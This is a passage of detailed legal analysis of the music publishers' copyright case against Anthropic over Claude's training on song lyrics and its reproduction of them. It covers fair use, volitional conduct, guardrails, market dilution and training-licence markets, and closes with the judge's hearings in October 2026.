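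Claude's responses to direct requests for lyrics are the hardest for Anthropic to defend as fair use. The publishers point out that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, testified that models should not output copyrighted content because "it's against the law to do so". His opinion doesn't bind a court, but it makes it awkward for Anthropic to argue the opposite. The publishers also cite *Harper & Row*, in which the Supreme Court held that a magazine's use of about 300 words from Gerald Ford's memoir, a manuscript of more than 200,000 words, was not fair. The Court gave a lot of weight to the memoir being unpublished. *Leadsinger*, the karaoke case, is a closer match because it concerned published lyrics.

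Mash-ups are harder to treat as a group, so a single ruling on all of them would be difficult to justify. The publishers call them unlicensed commercial remixes and rely on *Dr. Seuss v. ComicMix*, in which the Ninth Circuit rejected fair use for a book that combined Dr. Seuss's *Oh, the Places You'll Go!* with *Star Trek*. But a user who asks Claude to rewrite a love song to ridicule its sentimentality may have a good parody defence under *Campbell*. According to Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says*, Lee suggested in October that some mash-ups might be fair use.

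### What the publishers can show

The publishers' investigators asked Claude for the lyrics to each of the 499 songs and, according to the motion, received verbatim or near-verbatim copies of every one. Dozens of indirect requests and prompts for derivative works also produced copied lyrics. Claude often named the song it was copying. Robert Leonard, a linguistics professor the publishers hired as an expert, compared the outputs with the lyrics and found substantially verbatim overlap.

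The comparison helps the publishers prove copying. A copyright owner must show that the defendant copied the work and did not arrive at the same words independently. In *Ambrosetti v. Oregon Catholic Press* (2025), the Ninth Circuit discussed "striking similarity", a resemblance so close that it rules out independent creation. Claude could not plausibly have produced 499 existing lyrics by chance, so the publishers are in a strong position on this point.

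This record is very different from the one in *Kadrey*, where even adversarial prompts extracted only 50-token fragments. The nature of the works may explain some of the difference. Language models tend to memorise text that appears many times in their training data, and a hit song's lyrics appear on many websites. Lyrics are also short, so a 300-word output that would be a tiny part of a novel may be an entire song.

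The investigators' tests cannot establish how often ordinary users receive lyrics. According to PayAuthors, Anthropic says that the publishers' own agents prompted many of the outputs in evidence. The first of the publishers' two replies is that copying for a copyright owner's investigator is still copying. They cite trial court decisions that accepted investigators' evidence. In one, about a device for streaming films and television, the investigators' access to the plaintiffs' material was enough to show that users had access too.

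The publishers' other reply is more useful for proving market harm. Music Business Worldwide's *Infringement on a massive scale* reports that they cite Anthropic's own records, which they say show Claude reproducing lyrics for users in response to a wide range of prompts. The publishers lacked such evidence earlier in the case. In March 2025, Judge Lee dismissed their contributory and vicarious claims because it was not enough to allege that unidentified users might ask for lyrics, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Concord Music Group, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* (2025). If Anthropic's records show what the publishers say, Anthropic's point about the publishers' agents explains only part of the evidence.

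### The market for licensed lyrics

People can already read lyrics online through services that pay for them. The publishers license lyrics to the aggregators LyricFind and Musixmatch, websites such as Genius, Spotify and Apple Music, and Facebook and YouTube. The aggregators supply search engines and other sites. People can use these services to look up a song, identify it from a half-remembered line or find a translation. The publishers say Claude has answered all three kinds of request without a licence.

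The publishers claim that Claude's reproduction of lyrics deprives them of fees and makes their existing licences less valuable. A lyric site that loses its visitors to Claude will have less reason to renew its licence, or less money to do so. The publishers argue that they don't have to count the visitors already lost. They rely on *McGucken v. Pub Ocean* (2022), a Ninth Circuit decision about a website that used a photographer's pictures without permission. They cite it for the rule that a copyright owner need only show that the use would harm the market if it became widespread. If every AI company gave out lyrics for free, it is hard to see who would keep paying for them.

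This is a stronger theory of harm than the ones that failed in the book cases. Alsup and Chhabria refused to count lost training fees because they did not think authors had a right to charge for a transformative use. That objection does not apply here, because a lyric's owner plainly holds the right to display it and already sells that right, and a chatbot that prints the words for someone who wants to read them has not transformed them. Alsup drew the same distinction when he discussed *Texaco*, the photocopying case.

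The publishers describe a second market, in which they license lyrics for samples, remixes, sheet music, karaoke, greeting cards and merchandise. They argue that Claude's altered versions compete with these adaptations. This competition seems less certain. A company that wants to print a famous chorus on a greeting card still needs a licence, even if it gets the words from Claude. The argument is stronger where a customer who would have paid for an adapted lyric has Claude write one instead.

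Market harm is easiest to prove when a user asks for a particular song, because that person wanted the lyrics and could have gone to a licensed site. Someone who wanted a new song about Buddy Holly and got part of "American Pie" was not looking for McLean's words. The copying may still infringe, but it is less likely to have replaced a visit to a licensed site.

### Who does the copying when Claude prints a lyric?

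Anthropic first answers the output claim with the volitional conduct rule, which it says makes the person who types the prompt the direct infringer. Despite its name, the rule concerns whether the defendant caused the infringement, not whether it meant to infringe. In *Perfect 10 v. Giganews* (2017), users had uploaded copyrighted photographs to an online discussion network, and Giganews's servers automatically stored and sent them to other users. The Ninth Circuit held that Giganews was not a direct infringer, because it had only run a system that responded to what its users did.

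*Fox Broadcasting v. Dish Network* (2014) is perhaps the best precedent for Anthropic. Dish sold a video recorder with a feature that copied every prime-time programme on the four main networks. The Ninth Circuit thought the customer who switched the feature on had made the copies, even though Dish had designed it and chosen the networks. Anthropic can argue that Claude likewise makes a copy only when somebody asks.

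Giganews's users, however, supplied the photographs, and Dish's customers were recording broadcasts they had paid to receive. A Claude user supplies at most a song title. Anthropic collected the lyrics and trained the model that reproduces them, so Claude is more like a copy shop that keeps the songbook and prints pages on request than a photocopier in a library.

The publishers base this argument on *VHT v. Zillow* (2019), a case about photographs on a property website. Under that decision, a company acts with volition if it exercises control beyond the general operation of its site, selects material for upload, download, transmission or storage, or instigates the copying. Zillow was not directly liable for photographs that estate agents supplied for their listings, but it was liable for some photographs that its own staff had selected and tagged for a searchable collection of home design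 ideas. The publishers say that Anthropic similarly selected its training data. Anthropic's best response is that it selected vast quantities of web text and no particular song.

The publishers also argue that a ruling for Anthropic would turn people who never requested a copy into infringers. This argument is strongest when lyrics appear in response to prompts that didn't ask for them, because a user who asks for something original hasn't chosen what to copy, while one who asks for the words to a named song has. These unrequested lyrics are the best proof of Anthropic's responsibility, but they did the least harm to the lyric market, so the publishers also need the outputs that users requested.

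If the person who types the prompt does the copying, as Anthropic argues, then nobody infringes when that person is an investigator working for the copyright owner. That may be why Anthropic makes the two points together. A ruling for Anthropic on volition would therefore rule out most of the investigators' 499 examples as evidence of direct infringement, though they would still show what Claude could do.

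### Guardrails and the agreement of January 2025

Developers can add guardrails by training a model to decline requests for lyrics, screening what users type, or checking a response against copyrighted text before the user sees it. According to PayAuthors, the publishers argue that these measures show that Anthropic controls what Claude outputs and therefore acts with volition. They reason that Anthropic is responsible when Claude reproduces lyrics because it can stop Claude from doing so.

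The argument that guardrails prove control is weaker than it looks, because almost any company that runs an online service can block some material, and *VHT* requires control beyond general operation of the service. In that case, the Ninth Circuit counted it in Zillow's favour that its system for managing listing photographs was built to protect copyright. Treating safeguards as proof of control would also put developers that install them at a disadvantage to those that do not. The publishers have a stronger argument when they rely on Anthropic's choice of training data, which would make it responsible for the outputs with or without guardrails.

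The two sides also disagree about when Anthropic adopted its copyright guardrails. The publishers now say it did so only after they sued in October 2023. Anthropic says it has long had guardrails against reproducing lyrics and later strengthened them. The publishers' current position is in tension with their earlier one. To support their contributory infringement claim, they had to allege that Anthropic knew users were getting lyrics, and they pointed to guardrails as evidence. Loeb & Loeb reports that Judge Lee found those allegations sufficient in October 2025, and Law360's *Music Publishers Can Pursue Copyright Suit Against Anthropic* adds that those guardrails dated from before the suit.

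Lee was deciding only whether the claim could go forward, so she made no finding about what Anthropic did and when. Both accounts might be true if the company had limited guardrails at first and much better ones later. The publishers have dropped the contributory claim, so they no longer need early guardrails to prove knowledge. Late guardrails now help them more, because they can argue that Anthropic released Claude without adequate protection and acted only when it faced a lawsuit.

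An agreement partly governs Anthropic's later conduct. The publishers had asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that would apply until the case was decided, covering both Claude's outputs and the use of their lyrics to train new models. The two sides settled the part about outputs on 30 December 2024, and Lee approved their agreement a few days later. Anthropic promised to keep its existing guardrails and to apply comparable ones to future models and products. The publishers may notify Anthropic when they think the guardrails are failing, and it must investigate and reply. The law firm Pillsbury describes this as a partial injunction.

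Anthropic did not admit that any output had infringed, and it did not agree to stop training on lyrics. Lee refused the rest of the injunction in March 2025, partly because the publishers had not shown that they would suffer irreparable harm without it. The agreement reduced the number of lyrics reaching users while the case continued, but did not settle the dispute over what had happened before.

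How well Claude's guardrails work matters for both fair use and volition. In both book rulings, the judges counted effective safeguards in the developer's favor. Anthropic had filters, and Meta had given Llama extra training that stopped it from repeating text. Anthropic wants its guardrails to count in its favor here too, but the lyrics that got past them make that harder to argue.

### Can the training be fair if some outputs infringe?

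One view is that Judge Lee should decide separately whether the training and the output are fair use. *Warhol* requires courts to consider each use by itself, and training a model is a different act from printing a song for a user. A singer may lawfully memorize a hundred songs and still need permission to publish the words of one. On this view, a lyric that gets past Anthropic's filters is a reason to make the company pay for that output, but not a reason to rule against the training copies, most of whose effects have nothing to do with songs.

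Judging training separately from outputs also has a practical advantage. If the fairness of training depended on every later output, a developer could not know when it trained a model whether the copying was lawful, because a better filter, or a user who found a way around it, might change the answer. But courts often judge copying by what the copier later did with the copies, as the appeals court did in the Google Books case.

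Alsup's order in *Bartz* supports both approaches. He judged each use separately, and when the authors worried that Anthropic's scanned library might lead to further copies, he answered that those copies would "remain redressable separately". By the same logic, the publishers could sue over Claude's outputs without disturbing his ruling on training. But when he approved the training copies, he relied on the absence of infringing output under three of the four fair use factors.

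His discussion of the third factor suggests a middle course. He wrote that the benefits of training on well-written books "were not offset by revelations to the public" of any part of them. Because an offset is a matter of degree, a judge who followed this reasoning could accept a few leaks from a model with many other uses but take a different view of a model that would recite any song on request. The publishers' success with all 499 songs is important because it suggests that the problem went well beyond a few leaks, at least when their investigators ran the tests.

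The connection between outputs and training is more direct in *Kadrey*. Judge Chhabria treated regurgitation as one way that training itself can harm the market. He was applying the fourth fair use factor to Meta's training copies, and no claim over outputs remained in the case by then. Under his approach, evidence that Claude recites lyrics counts against fair use for the training as well as supporting a separate claim over the outputs.

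Reproducing the lyrics would not automatically defeat the training defence, because Chhabria generally expected a decisive showing of harm when a use was highly transformative. He thought that even training a model designed to create works "substantially similar" to its sources would probably be somewhat transformative. If the publishers prove that Anthropic wanted Claude to supply lyrics, they weaken Anthropic's position on the first factor and need less proof of harm on the fourth. If they prove only that Claude could supply lyrics, they have to rely mainly on proof of harm.

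The result may then depend on how Judge Lee describes the conduct she has to imagine becoming widespread. If every AI company trained on lyrics and released a model that recited them on request, the market for licensed lyrics would probably collapse. If they all trained on the same lyrics but added filters that nearly always worked, lyric sites would lose very little. Anthropic may have done both at different times, so Lee could reach different conclusions about earlier and later versions of Claude.

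Even if Anthropic won on volition, Claude's outputs would still matter to whether training was fair use. Chhabria asked what people could get from Llama, not who would be legally responsible when they got it. A reader who gets a lyric from Claude doesn't need a licensed site, whether the law treats Anthropic or the reader as the copier. Volition is also no defence to the training claim itself, because Anthropic made the training copies without any user's involvement.

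If Lee keeps training and outputs separate, however, Anthropic could win on both. She might find the training fair because the outputs are a different use, and then hold users responsible for the outputs. Because the publishers no longer have their contributory and vicarious claims, they would recover nothing in this case for lyrics Claude reproduces. That outcome would be hard to reconcile with Alsup's remark about "a different case", since the infringing outputs would have made no difference.

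For the publishers, winning on outputs alone could bring as much in statutory damages as winning on both claims. Copyright law sets these damages for each work, however many times the defendant infringed it. The maximum is $150,000 a work for wilful infringement, so the limit for 499 songs is about $75 million, whether Anthropic infringed them in training, in Claude's outputs or in both. Losing on training as well would restrict Anthropic more, because it may then need licences to use the lyrics in future models, or have to leave them out. If only the outputs infringe, it can keep training on lyrics and improve its filters.

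## Do new AI lyrics and lost licence fees count as market harm?

The publishers say that training Claude harms them in two other ways, even if Claude never repeats an existing lyric. Synthetic lyrics compete with theirs, and Anthropic pays nothing for the right to train on their songs. Alsup and Chhabria disagreed about whether the first harm counts, but both refused to count the second. The publishers have more evidence of the first harm, known as market dilution, than the plaintiffs had in *Kadrey*, but little of it concerns Claude, and Universal has told investors that dilution is not a material problem. The publishers' claim for lost fees depends mainly on whether the training was transformative.

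### The case for counting dilution

In Concord Music Group's motion, the publishers quote Chhabria's account of how AI can flood a market and his prediction that dilution will often decide cases like this one. Their other main authority is the US Copyright Office, the federal agency that registers copyrights and advises Congress on them. In a prepublication version of *Generative AI Training*, the third part of its study of copyright and AI, released in May 2025, the Office wrote that the speed and scale of AI output "pose a serious risk of diluting markets" for works like those in the training data. If thousands of AI-written romance novels go on sale, readers will probably buy fewer of the human-written ones that the AI trained on.

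The Office based this view on the wording of the fourth factor, which refers to the "effect" of a use on the market without limiting which effects count. The RIAA makes the same point in its brief for the publishers. It adds that the Supreme Court in *Warhol* called substitution copyright's "bête noire", and argues that a new song can substitute for an old one without copying any of its words.

The publishers apply the theory to streaming, arguing that when an algorithm puts a song with AI-written lyrics on a Spotify playlist, it takes a place that a human-written song could have had. They also expect AI songs to "crowd out" new songwriters, much as Chhabria worried about the next Agatha Christie. This second harm fits their case less well because the fourth factor concerns the market for the copyrighted works, which here are 499 existing songs, many of them famous. Discouraging future songwriters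 matters to the purpose of copyright, but it does not reduce the value of existing lyrics such as those of the Rolling Stones.

### Why Anthropic's side calls the theory novel

Anthropic replies in its brief, quoted by Complete Music Update, that fair use law concerns "substitution, not competition". No lyric Claude writes replaces any particular lyric in its training data, so on this view the publishers are complaining only about a new competitor. Anthropic says the proper question is whether it used the originals for the same purpose, or a highly similar one. But that test comes from the first fair use factor and does not settle which harms count under the fourth, where Chhabria was willing to count indirect substitution.

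Anthropic's supporters have a stronger argument when they say the theory is new. CCIA points out that neither the Supreme Court nor the Ninth Circuit has ever treated new, non-infringing expression as market harm. In their *Brief of Amici Curiae Copyright Law Professors*, Edward Lee and Rebecca Tushnet add that Judge Lee would be the first federal judge to reject a fair use defence because of dilution. She would be relying on Chhabria's dictum and a Copyright Office report that is not final. The Supreme Court held in *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024) that federal courts do not have to defer to an agency's reading of a statute, and the Office itself called dilution "uncharted territory".

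The two professors also argue that the dilution theory would give publishers control over whole genres, which nobody can own. They rely on *Yonay v. Paramount Pictures* (2026), in which a journalist's heirs sued over the sequel to *Top Gun*, a film based on his magazine article. The Ninth Circuit ruled for the studio because the sequel and the article shared only facts and ideas, which copyright does not protect. The professors say that a new country song by Claude likewise shares only its genre with an old one.

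The RIAA had anticipated this argument, which Edward Lee first made in an academic article. The RIAA answers that Anthropic infringed during training, when it copied complete lyrics. In *Yonay*, the court decided whether a new work infringed an old one, but the publishers do not claim that synthetic lyrics infringe. They say competition from those lyrics is a reason not to excuse the copying that made them possible.

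This is a good answer to *Yonay*, but it doesn't settle what Claude learned from the old lyrics that lets it write new ones. The competition draws on what copyright protects if Claude learned from songwriters' particular choices of words, but not if it mostly learned rhyme schemes, verse-and-chorus structure and the stock themes of country music, which anyone may use. Chhabria thought that models trained on books learn from the writers' protected choices. Lyrics are shorter and often follow set patterns, so the unprotected elements may account for more of what a model learns from them.

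Lee and Tushnet's most ambitious argument is that denying fair use because of dilution would be unconstitutional, since it would penalise people's speech for its content, namely song lyrics, and for the choice to write it with AI. They cite a song that Chief Justice John Roberts's son created with AI as an example of such speech. They ask Judge Lee to interpret the fair use provision to avoid this problem. Technology groups represented by the law firm Constantine Cannon also call the dilution theory unconstitutional.

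But the publishers are suing over Anthropic's copies, and a ruling for them would not bar anyone from writing lyrics with AI. Developers could still train on licensed or out-of-copyright songs. In *Eldred v. Ashcroft* (2003), the Supreme Court held that a copyright law needs no separate free speech review if it leaves copyright's "traditional contours" unchanged. The professors say that dilution alters those contours because fair use has never worked this way. Their constitutional argument therefore depends on the question of copyright law that divided Alsup and Chhabria.

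EFF instead argues from history that courts should not extend copyright on the strength of predictions about a new technology. When Sony introduced a home video recorder in 1975, the film industry compared it to the Boston Strangler and sued. The Supreme Court ruled for Sony in 1984, and the studios later made a great deal of money from home video. CCIA tells a similar story about publishers and photocopiers. These examples are a good reason to distrust forecasts of ruin, but neither machine could produce a new film or textbook. Chhabria treated generative AI differently from earlier tools because it can produce new works.

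### How the evidence compares with Kadrey

The publishers have largely filled the first of the four gaps that Chhabria found in the authors' evidence, which was whether the model could write competing works. Claude can clearly write lyrics, and the publishers count nearly 120,000 requests to it for synthetic lyrics over six months. They also cite Anthropic's research, in which Claude interviewed creative professionals who use it. According to Concord Music Group's motion, some of these professionals feared "streaming platform saturation" and a collapse of the "artistic economy".

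If the count is complete, there were about 650 requests a day, which is small compared with the output of companies that generate whole songs. The RIAA says that products such as the song generator Suno are believed to make millions of songs every day. It cites a Billboard report on a Suno investor presentation, according to which the service produces as much music every two weeks as Spotify has in its entire catalogue. A request for lyrics also does not necessarily lead to a released song, since some people presumably want lyrics for private use, such as a verse for a birthday card.

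The second gap concerns whether AI works compete with the plaintiffs' own. The publishers say that their harm is "not hypothetical". Complete Music Update reports their claim that AI songs "created with tools like Claude" are filling the streaming services and "even climbing the Billboard charts". The charts are better evidence than the articles about Amazon in *Kadrey*, because a song that reaches them has an audience. But the phrase "tools like Claude" does not establish that Claude wrote the words to any of those songs. The two professors say that the publishers' specific examples amount to one YouTube video with 31,000 views and a study of uploads by the streaming service Deezer.

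The third gap is the size of the loss. The publishers offer expert evidence but, as Lee and Tushnet point out, no financial data showing that they have lost money. The RIAA cites a December 2024 forecast by CISAC, an international federation of authors' societies, that generative AI may reduce creators' revenues by 24%. The forecast covers creators in general, so it is weak evidence about these publishers or these songs.

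The fourth gap is how much of the loss comes from training on copyrighted works. The publishers say in general terms that Claude can write lyrics because Anthropic copied human ones. To meet Chhabria's test, they would need to show how much worse Claude would be if Anthropic had trained it only on licensed songs, other text it was free to use, and songs published before 1931, which are out of copyright in the United States. This may be the hardest gap to fill, because only a few companies could train a comparable model without the lyrics, and Anthropic has no reason to do it for the publishers.

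### What Universal told investors

The best evidence for Anthropic comes from Universal Music Group, whose publishing companies are among the plaintiffs. In March 2026 Universal told investors that it saw "no indication that AI royalty dilution is a material issue" for its revenue, as Complete Music Update reports. The two professors quote Michael Nash, an executive vice president at Universal, telling an investor conference on 11 March that people had "massively over-extrapolated" the risk of dilution from a few anecdotes, and that Universal was not particularly worried about it. Twelve days later, Universal's publishing companies and the other plaintiffs told Judge Lee that dilution was causing them serious harm.

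These statements are awkward for the publishers but do not disprove their case. Concord and ABKCO did not make them. Universal sells recordings as well as managing songs. A loss too small to matter to investors in a company that earns billions a year could still matter to its songwriters. An executive at an investor conference also has reason to sound confident. The fourth factor covers potential markets, so the publishers can argue that the harm is still to come.

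Even so, Universal knows its own royalty income better than anyone. In *Kadrey*, Meta had a study of book sales, which was more rigorous than Universal's remark to investors, but the remark has the advantage of coming from Anthropic's opponent. Anthropic needs such evidence because it has the burden of proving fair use, and the Supreme Court said in *Campbell* that a defendant would find it hard to do that without favourable evidence about the relevant markets.

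The statements hurt the publishers' motion more than their chances at trial. To win summary judgment on dilution, the publishers must show that nobody could reasonably dispute the harm, and one of their own parent companies has disputed it. On Anthropic's motion, Judge Lee must read the evidence in the publishers' favour, and they need only enough to justify a trial. The requests to Claude and the songs on the charts might be enough if she adopts Chhabria's test, but they would make no difference under Alsup's.

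### A streaming royalty pool in numbers

The publishers' most specific account of how AI songs cost them money is about how streaming services pay. A service such as Spotify puts a share of its revenue into a pool and divides the pool in proportion to how often subscribers play each song. Uploading more songs does not enlarge the pool, so every play of an AI song reduces the share left for everyone else. The Copyright Office also mentioned this effect in its report.

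Suppose a service pays $10 million a month to use songs, and its subscribers play songs one billion times that month. One group of publishers controls the songs behind 100 million of those plays, so it receives 10% of that money, or $1 million.

AI songs then get 20 million plays a month. If people play them in place of human songs of every kind, the total stays at one billion, the group's plays fall by 2% to 98 million, and its income falls to $980,000. If people play the AI songs in addition to everything they played before, the group keeps its 100 million plays but the total rises to 1.02 billion, so its share drops to about 9.8% and its income to roughly $980,400. The group loses about $20,000 a month in both cases.

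The second version helps the publishers in one respect. Chhabria thought readers' loyalty would protect famous authors, but loyalty gives less protection in a royalty pool. Even if Rolling Stones fans never play AI songs, other subscribers' plays of them reduce what the Stones' publisher receives.

It also exposes a legal weakness. Nobody in the second version gave up a human song for an AI one, so there was no substitution in the ordinary sense. The loss came entirely from the formula for dividing the pool, and a popular new song by a human writer would have had the same effect. Anthropic's distinction between substitution and competition is most persuasive here.

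Only part of the $20,000 loss would be harm that Anthropic caused. If Claude wrote the words for one in ten of the AI plays, its share of the loss would be about $2,000. If half of those songs would have existed anyway, with words from a model that had never trained on copyrighted lyrics, Anthropic's copying would account for $1,000 a month, or 0.1% of the group's income.

The publishers would reject the first of those steps. Courts applying *Campbell* assume widespread copying, so the publishers could say that Claude's share of the AI songs is irrelevant. If every AI song in the example had AI-written words, the relevant loss would then be half of $20,000, or $10,000. Chhabria cited the same rule but also faulted the authors for offering no evidence about Llama in particular. He did not explain how much of the harm a plaintiff must trace to the defendant's own model.

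Even the larger figure rests on the assumption that the words cause the whole loss. Claude writes text and does not make recordings, so somebody has to set its lyrics to music and perform them, or use a song generator such as Suno. People may play the result for its tune or its singer's voice, and some AI tracks have no words. The RIAA correctly says that writing lyrics is often part of making an AI song, but much of its evidence concerns finished songs. The RIAA even attributes AI tracks to the copying of recordings, which is a different kind of training done by other companies.

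### Uploads and listening

The best public figures on AI songs come from Deezer, and they show that these songs make up a much larger share of uploads than of streams. In September 2025, Deezer was receiving more than 30,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, or 28% of all new music. By November, it was receiving more than 50,000. In *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (October 2026), Deezer reports nearly 90,000 a day and says that AI tracks now make up more than half of all uploads on peak days. They account for only 1–3% of streams, and up to 85% of streams of AI tracks in 2025 were fraudulent.

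Judge Lee should give the listening figures more weight, because an upload that nobody plays takes nothing from the royalty pool. If AI songs took 2% of the pool, as in the example, the effect on publishers would be real but small. AI music's share of listening may be growing. Nash told investors in March that it was less than 0.5% on Deezer, although he and Deezer may have counted differently.

Streaming services can also limit the damage. Deezer labels AI tracks and leaves them out of its recommendations, and according to Nash it excludes them from the royalty pool. Spotify said in September 2025 that it had removed millions of "spammy" tracks. As the RIAA notes, Spotify acknowledged that such tracks "can dilute the royalty pool", which the publishers can use in their argument. But if the services keep most AI songs out of the pool, the harm may stay smaller than the publishers predict.

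### The market for training licences

The publishers' remaining claim of harm is that Anthropic's unpaid use of their lyrics undermines the market for training licences. PayAuthors reports Anthropic's answer that the publishers have no right to claim such a market. Both book rulings support Anthropic here, since Alsup and Chhabria thought it circular to count lost licence fees as harm.

The publishers respond that this market already exists. They say in Concord Music Group's motion that copyright owners have made hundreds of agreements with AI developers, and that they themselves have licensed songs to several companies for training. These companies include Udio, which generates music from written prompts, and Klay Vision, which is building an AI music service. The publishers cite *VHT v. Zillow*, in which the Ninth Circuit held that licences for a "handful" of photographs showed a market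 that was more than hypothetical.

The RIAA lists other deals, including Universal's and Warner's with Stability AI and the publisher Kobalt's with ElevenLabs. The deal closest to this case is from October 2025, when the publishing arms of Sony, Universal and Warner agreed to license lyrics to the lyric aggregator Musixmatch for use with AI. The RIAA also cites an estimate that developers and others spent $3.59 billion on AI training data of all kinds in 2025.

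The music publishers have a much stronger factual record than the plaintiffs in *Kadrey* did, and they control large catalogues that they are used to licensing in bulk. But Udio and Klay generate music, so they have an obvious reason to pay for songs. Their deals are weaker evidence of what the developer of a general-purpose model would pay for lyrics that it says it does not need. Universal's agreement with Udio also settled a lawsuit, so Udio may have been paying partly to end the litigation.

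### Does a real market break the circle?

The RIAA argues that the circularity problem arises only when the supposed market is theoretical. It says courts can avoid the problem by counting only fees from markets that are "traditional, reasonable, or likely to be developed". The Second Circuit applied this test in *Texaco*, a photocopying case, and counted the lost fees. The RIAA says that the decisions AI companies cite, including *Tresóna*, involved no real market.

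That account of the precedents is too simple. In *Bill Graham Archives v. Dorling Kindersley* (2006), one of the RIAA's examples, a book had reproduced old concert posters at a reduced size. The owner of the posters licensed its images and had been willing to license them for that book. The Second Circuit still refused to count the lost fees because it had found the use transformative. In *Tresóna*, a company whose business was licensing music sued over music for school choirs, and the Ninth Circuit rejected its claim. That decision is also hard to explain by the absence of a market.

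*Campbell* also gives reason to doubt that paying for a licence proves one was required. 2 Live Crew had offered to pay for permission to make its parody, and the Supreme Court did not count the offer against its fair use defence. People sometimes buy a licence they may not need because it costs less than a lawsuit. If each such purchase helped to prove that the use required a licence, cautious companies could narrow fair use for everyone else.

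A better precedent for the publishers is *Fox News v. TVEyes* (2018). TVEyes recorded television broadcasts and let its customers search for and watch clips. The Second Circuit found the service somewhat transformative but still counted Fox's lost licensing revenue as market harm and ruled for Fox. The decision does not bind Judge Lee, and TVEyes gave its customers the actual broadcasts. But it suggests that a judge who finds a use only slightly transformative can give lost fees some weight. Neither book ruling addressed that possibility, because both judges considered training highly transformative.

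In *Kadrey*, Meta illustrated its view with an artist who copies books to make confetti. The books' authors might like to charge for that, but copyright protects their expression, not every use of the paper. The RIAA replies that Claude's lyrics compete with songs, whereas confetti does not compete with books. The reply is fair, but it makes the claim for lost fees depend on dilution. The publishers may not need that claim if the competition counts as harm, and if it doesn't, Claude's training looks more like making confetti.

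The two sides also disagree about how a duty to pay would affect AI development. EFF warns that it would leave the technology to the few companies that can afford licences. Anthropic told the Copyright Office in 2023 that a rule requiring licences in every case would "effectively lock up access to the vast majority of works". The RIAA answers that streaming services have licensed tens of millions of recordings. The publishers' side has the stronger argument on professionally published lyrics, because a fairly small number of companies control the rights to most well-known songs. Its argument is much less convincing for the rest of the web, where millions of people own the text and few have anyone to negotiate for them.

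### What Judge Lee said in March 2025

Judge Lee considered the training licence market in March 2025, when she refused the publishers a preliminary injunction against further training on their lyrics. Loeb & Loeb notes that she thought the request too broad, since it would have covered hundreds of thousands of works, including songs the publishers had not yet acquired. The publishers also had to show that they would probably suffer irreparable harm, meaning harm that money could not put right.

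The publishers argued that Anthropic's training damaged their position in the licensing market. In a passage quoted by Sookman (2025), Judge Lee found that they had given no "details or specifics" about how the training had affected their ability to negotiate with other AI developers. She also found that they had not explained how it would harm "the emerging licensing market". According to Music Business Worldwide, she held that money could compensate for any harm.

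She did not decide whether the training was fair use. The publishers had urged courts to treat the use of copyrighted works in new technology markets with "caution and care". She did not disagree, but thought this principle helped Anthropic, because applying it would require her to consider the fair use defence and its effect on licensing, which she would not do at that stage.

Her ruling is therefore only a limited guide to the current motions. A loss that money can repair is not irreparable harm, but it can still count as market harm under the fourth fair use factor. The publishers had to prove their case for an injunction, whereas Anthropic has to prove fair use. The record has also changed, because the publicly announced deals with Udio, Klay and Musixmatch all date from autumn 2025.

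Those deals help show that a market exists, but they also suggest that Anthropic's free use of lyrics did not stop other developers from paying. The publishers would have a stronger case if they could name a developer that declined a licence, or paid less for one, because Anthropic had trained on lyrics without paying. Under *Campbell*, they can reply that Judge Lee should consider what would happen if every developer did what Anthropic did, in which case few would pay for lyrics. That is probably right, but it would be equally true of any use that courts allow without a licence, so the circularity problem returns.

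## What did Judge Lee ask in October 2026, and what followed?

Judge Lee heard argument on 21 October 2026 and seemed open to Anthropic's fair use defence. At another hearing on 30 October, she called Anthropic's arguments "slippery". On 4 November she dismissed claims in the publishers' BitTorrent suit, which covers more than 20,000 songs, but allowed the publishers to try again. No ruling on the 499 songs had emerged by early December.

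### The hearing of 21 October

The parties argued for a whole day in San Jose. Matt Oppenheim spoke for the publishers and Sonal Mehta for Anthropic, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Seeks Fair-Use Ruling on Claude's Training With Song Lyrics* (2026), which draws on Reuters' reporting. Oppenheim pointed to the nearly 120,000 requests for synthetic lyrics and said that AI-generated material could crowd the market. Mehta answered that training was transformative because it leads to new content, and that the publishers had identified no specific market harm involving Claude or any other large language model.

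Meta won *Kadrey* with much the same argument about missing evidence. Mehta's reference to other models matters because the publishers want Lee to consider what would happen if every developer did what Anthropic did. That argument helps them less if they cannot show harm from any language model. They can still reply that the harm only has to be likely.

Lee asked the publishers how Claude's ability to write lyrics supports their claim that demand for their works is under threat. Chhabria had found the same link missing from the authors' evidence in Kadrey. Someone who asks Claude for a verse about a local football team probably would not otherwise have paid for "American Pie".

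The answer to Lee's question could not change the result under Alsup's approach, so she was at least willing to consider the publishers' case under Chhabria's. That does not mean she accepts his theory. She could avoid deciding whether the law recognises dilution by finding that the publishers have not proved it.

Law360 reported that Judge Lee appeared open to Anthropic's defence of the training, said that mash-ups might be fair use, and asked how to "slice and dice" the case. Federal procedure lets her grant summary judgment on part of a claim and treat undisputed facts as settled for the rest of the case. She could, for example, hold that the training was fair use and that Claude infringed when it recited whole songs on request, and leave disputed facts about the mash-ups to a jury.

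Mash-ups may not affect the damages much. If the publishers win on the complete lyrics to all 499 songs, proving that Claude also remixed some of them would not raise the statutory maximum. Mash-ups matter more to a court order about Claude's future behaviour and to whether the training was fair use.

### What the briefs said about Bartz and Kadrey

News coverage of the hearing mentions *Bartz* and *Kadrey* only as background, so it is unclear what the lawyers said about either ruling or whether Lee asked about them. The briefs show how each side wanted her to read the two rulings.

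Anthropic cited both rulings to defend its training. The publishers argued in August that those cases were different because neither court had found infringing output or sufficient evidence of market harm, according to PayAuthors' summary of their brief.

The point about infringing output distinguishes both *Bartz* and *Kadrey* from this case, but the point about weak evidence distinguishes only *Kadrey*, because better evidence of competition would not have changed Alsup's mind in *Bartz*. To win on dilution, the publishers need Lee to disagree with *Bartz*.

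Anthropic filed its last brief on 8 September. It argued that training a general-purpose model required collecting essentially all the text publicly available on the web, and that it gathered lyrics only as a by-product, according to PayAuthors' *Anthropic replies that it needed essentially all public web text* (2026). Anthropic was responding to the argument that it had no justification for copying lyrics it did not particularly need.

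Alsup reasoned similarly when he did not make Anthropic justify each book separately. But he was deciding whether Anthropic had copied too much, and he had already found the purpose of the copying transformative, which is one of the things the publishers dispute. Anthropic's argument is also broad enough to cover almost anything on the public web, whatever the owner could show about that particular work.

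### The hearing of 30 October

Nine days later, according to Law360, Judge Lee called Anthropic's fair use arguments "slippery" and had an "overarching concern" that she could not get clear answers about the categories of AI output in the case.

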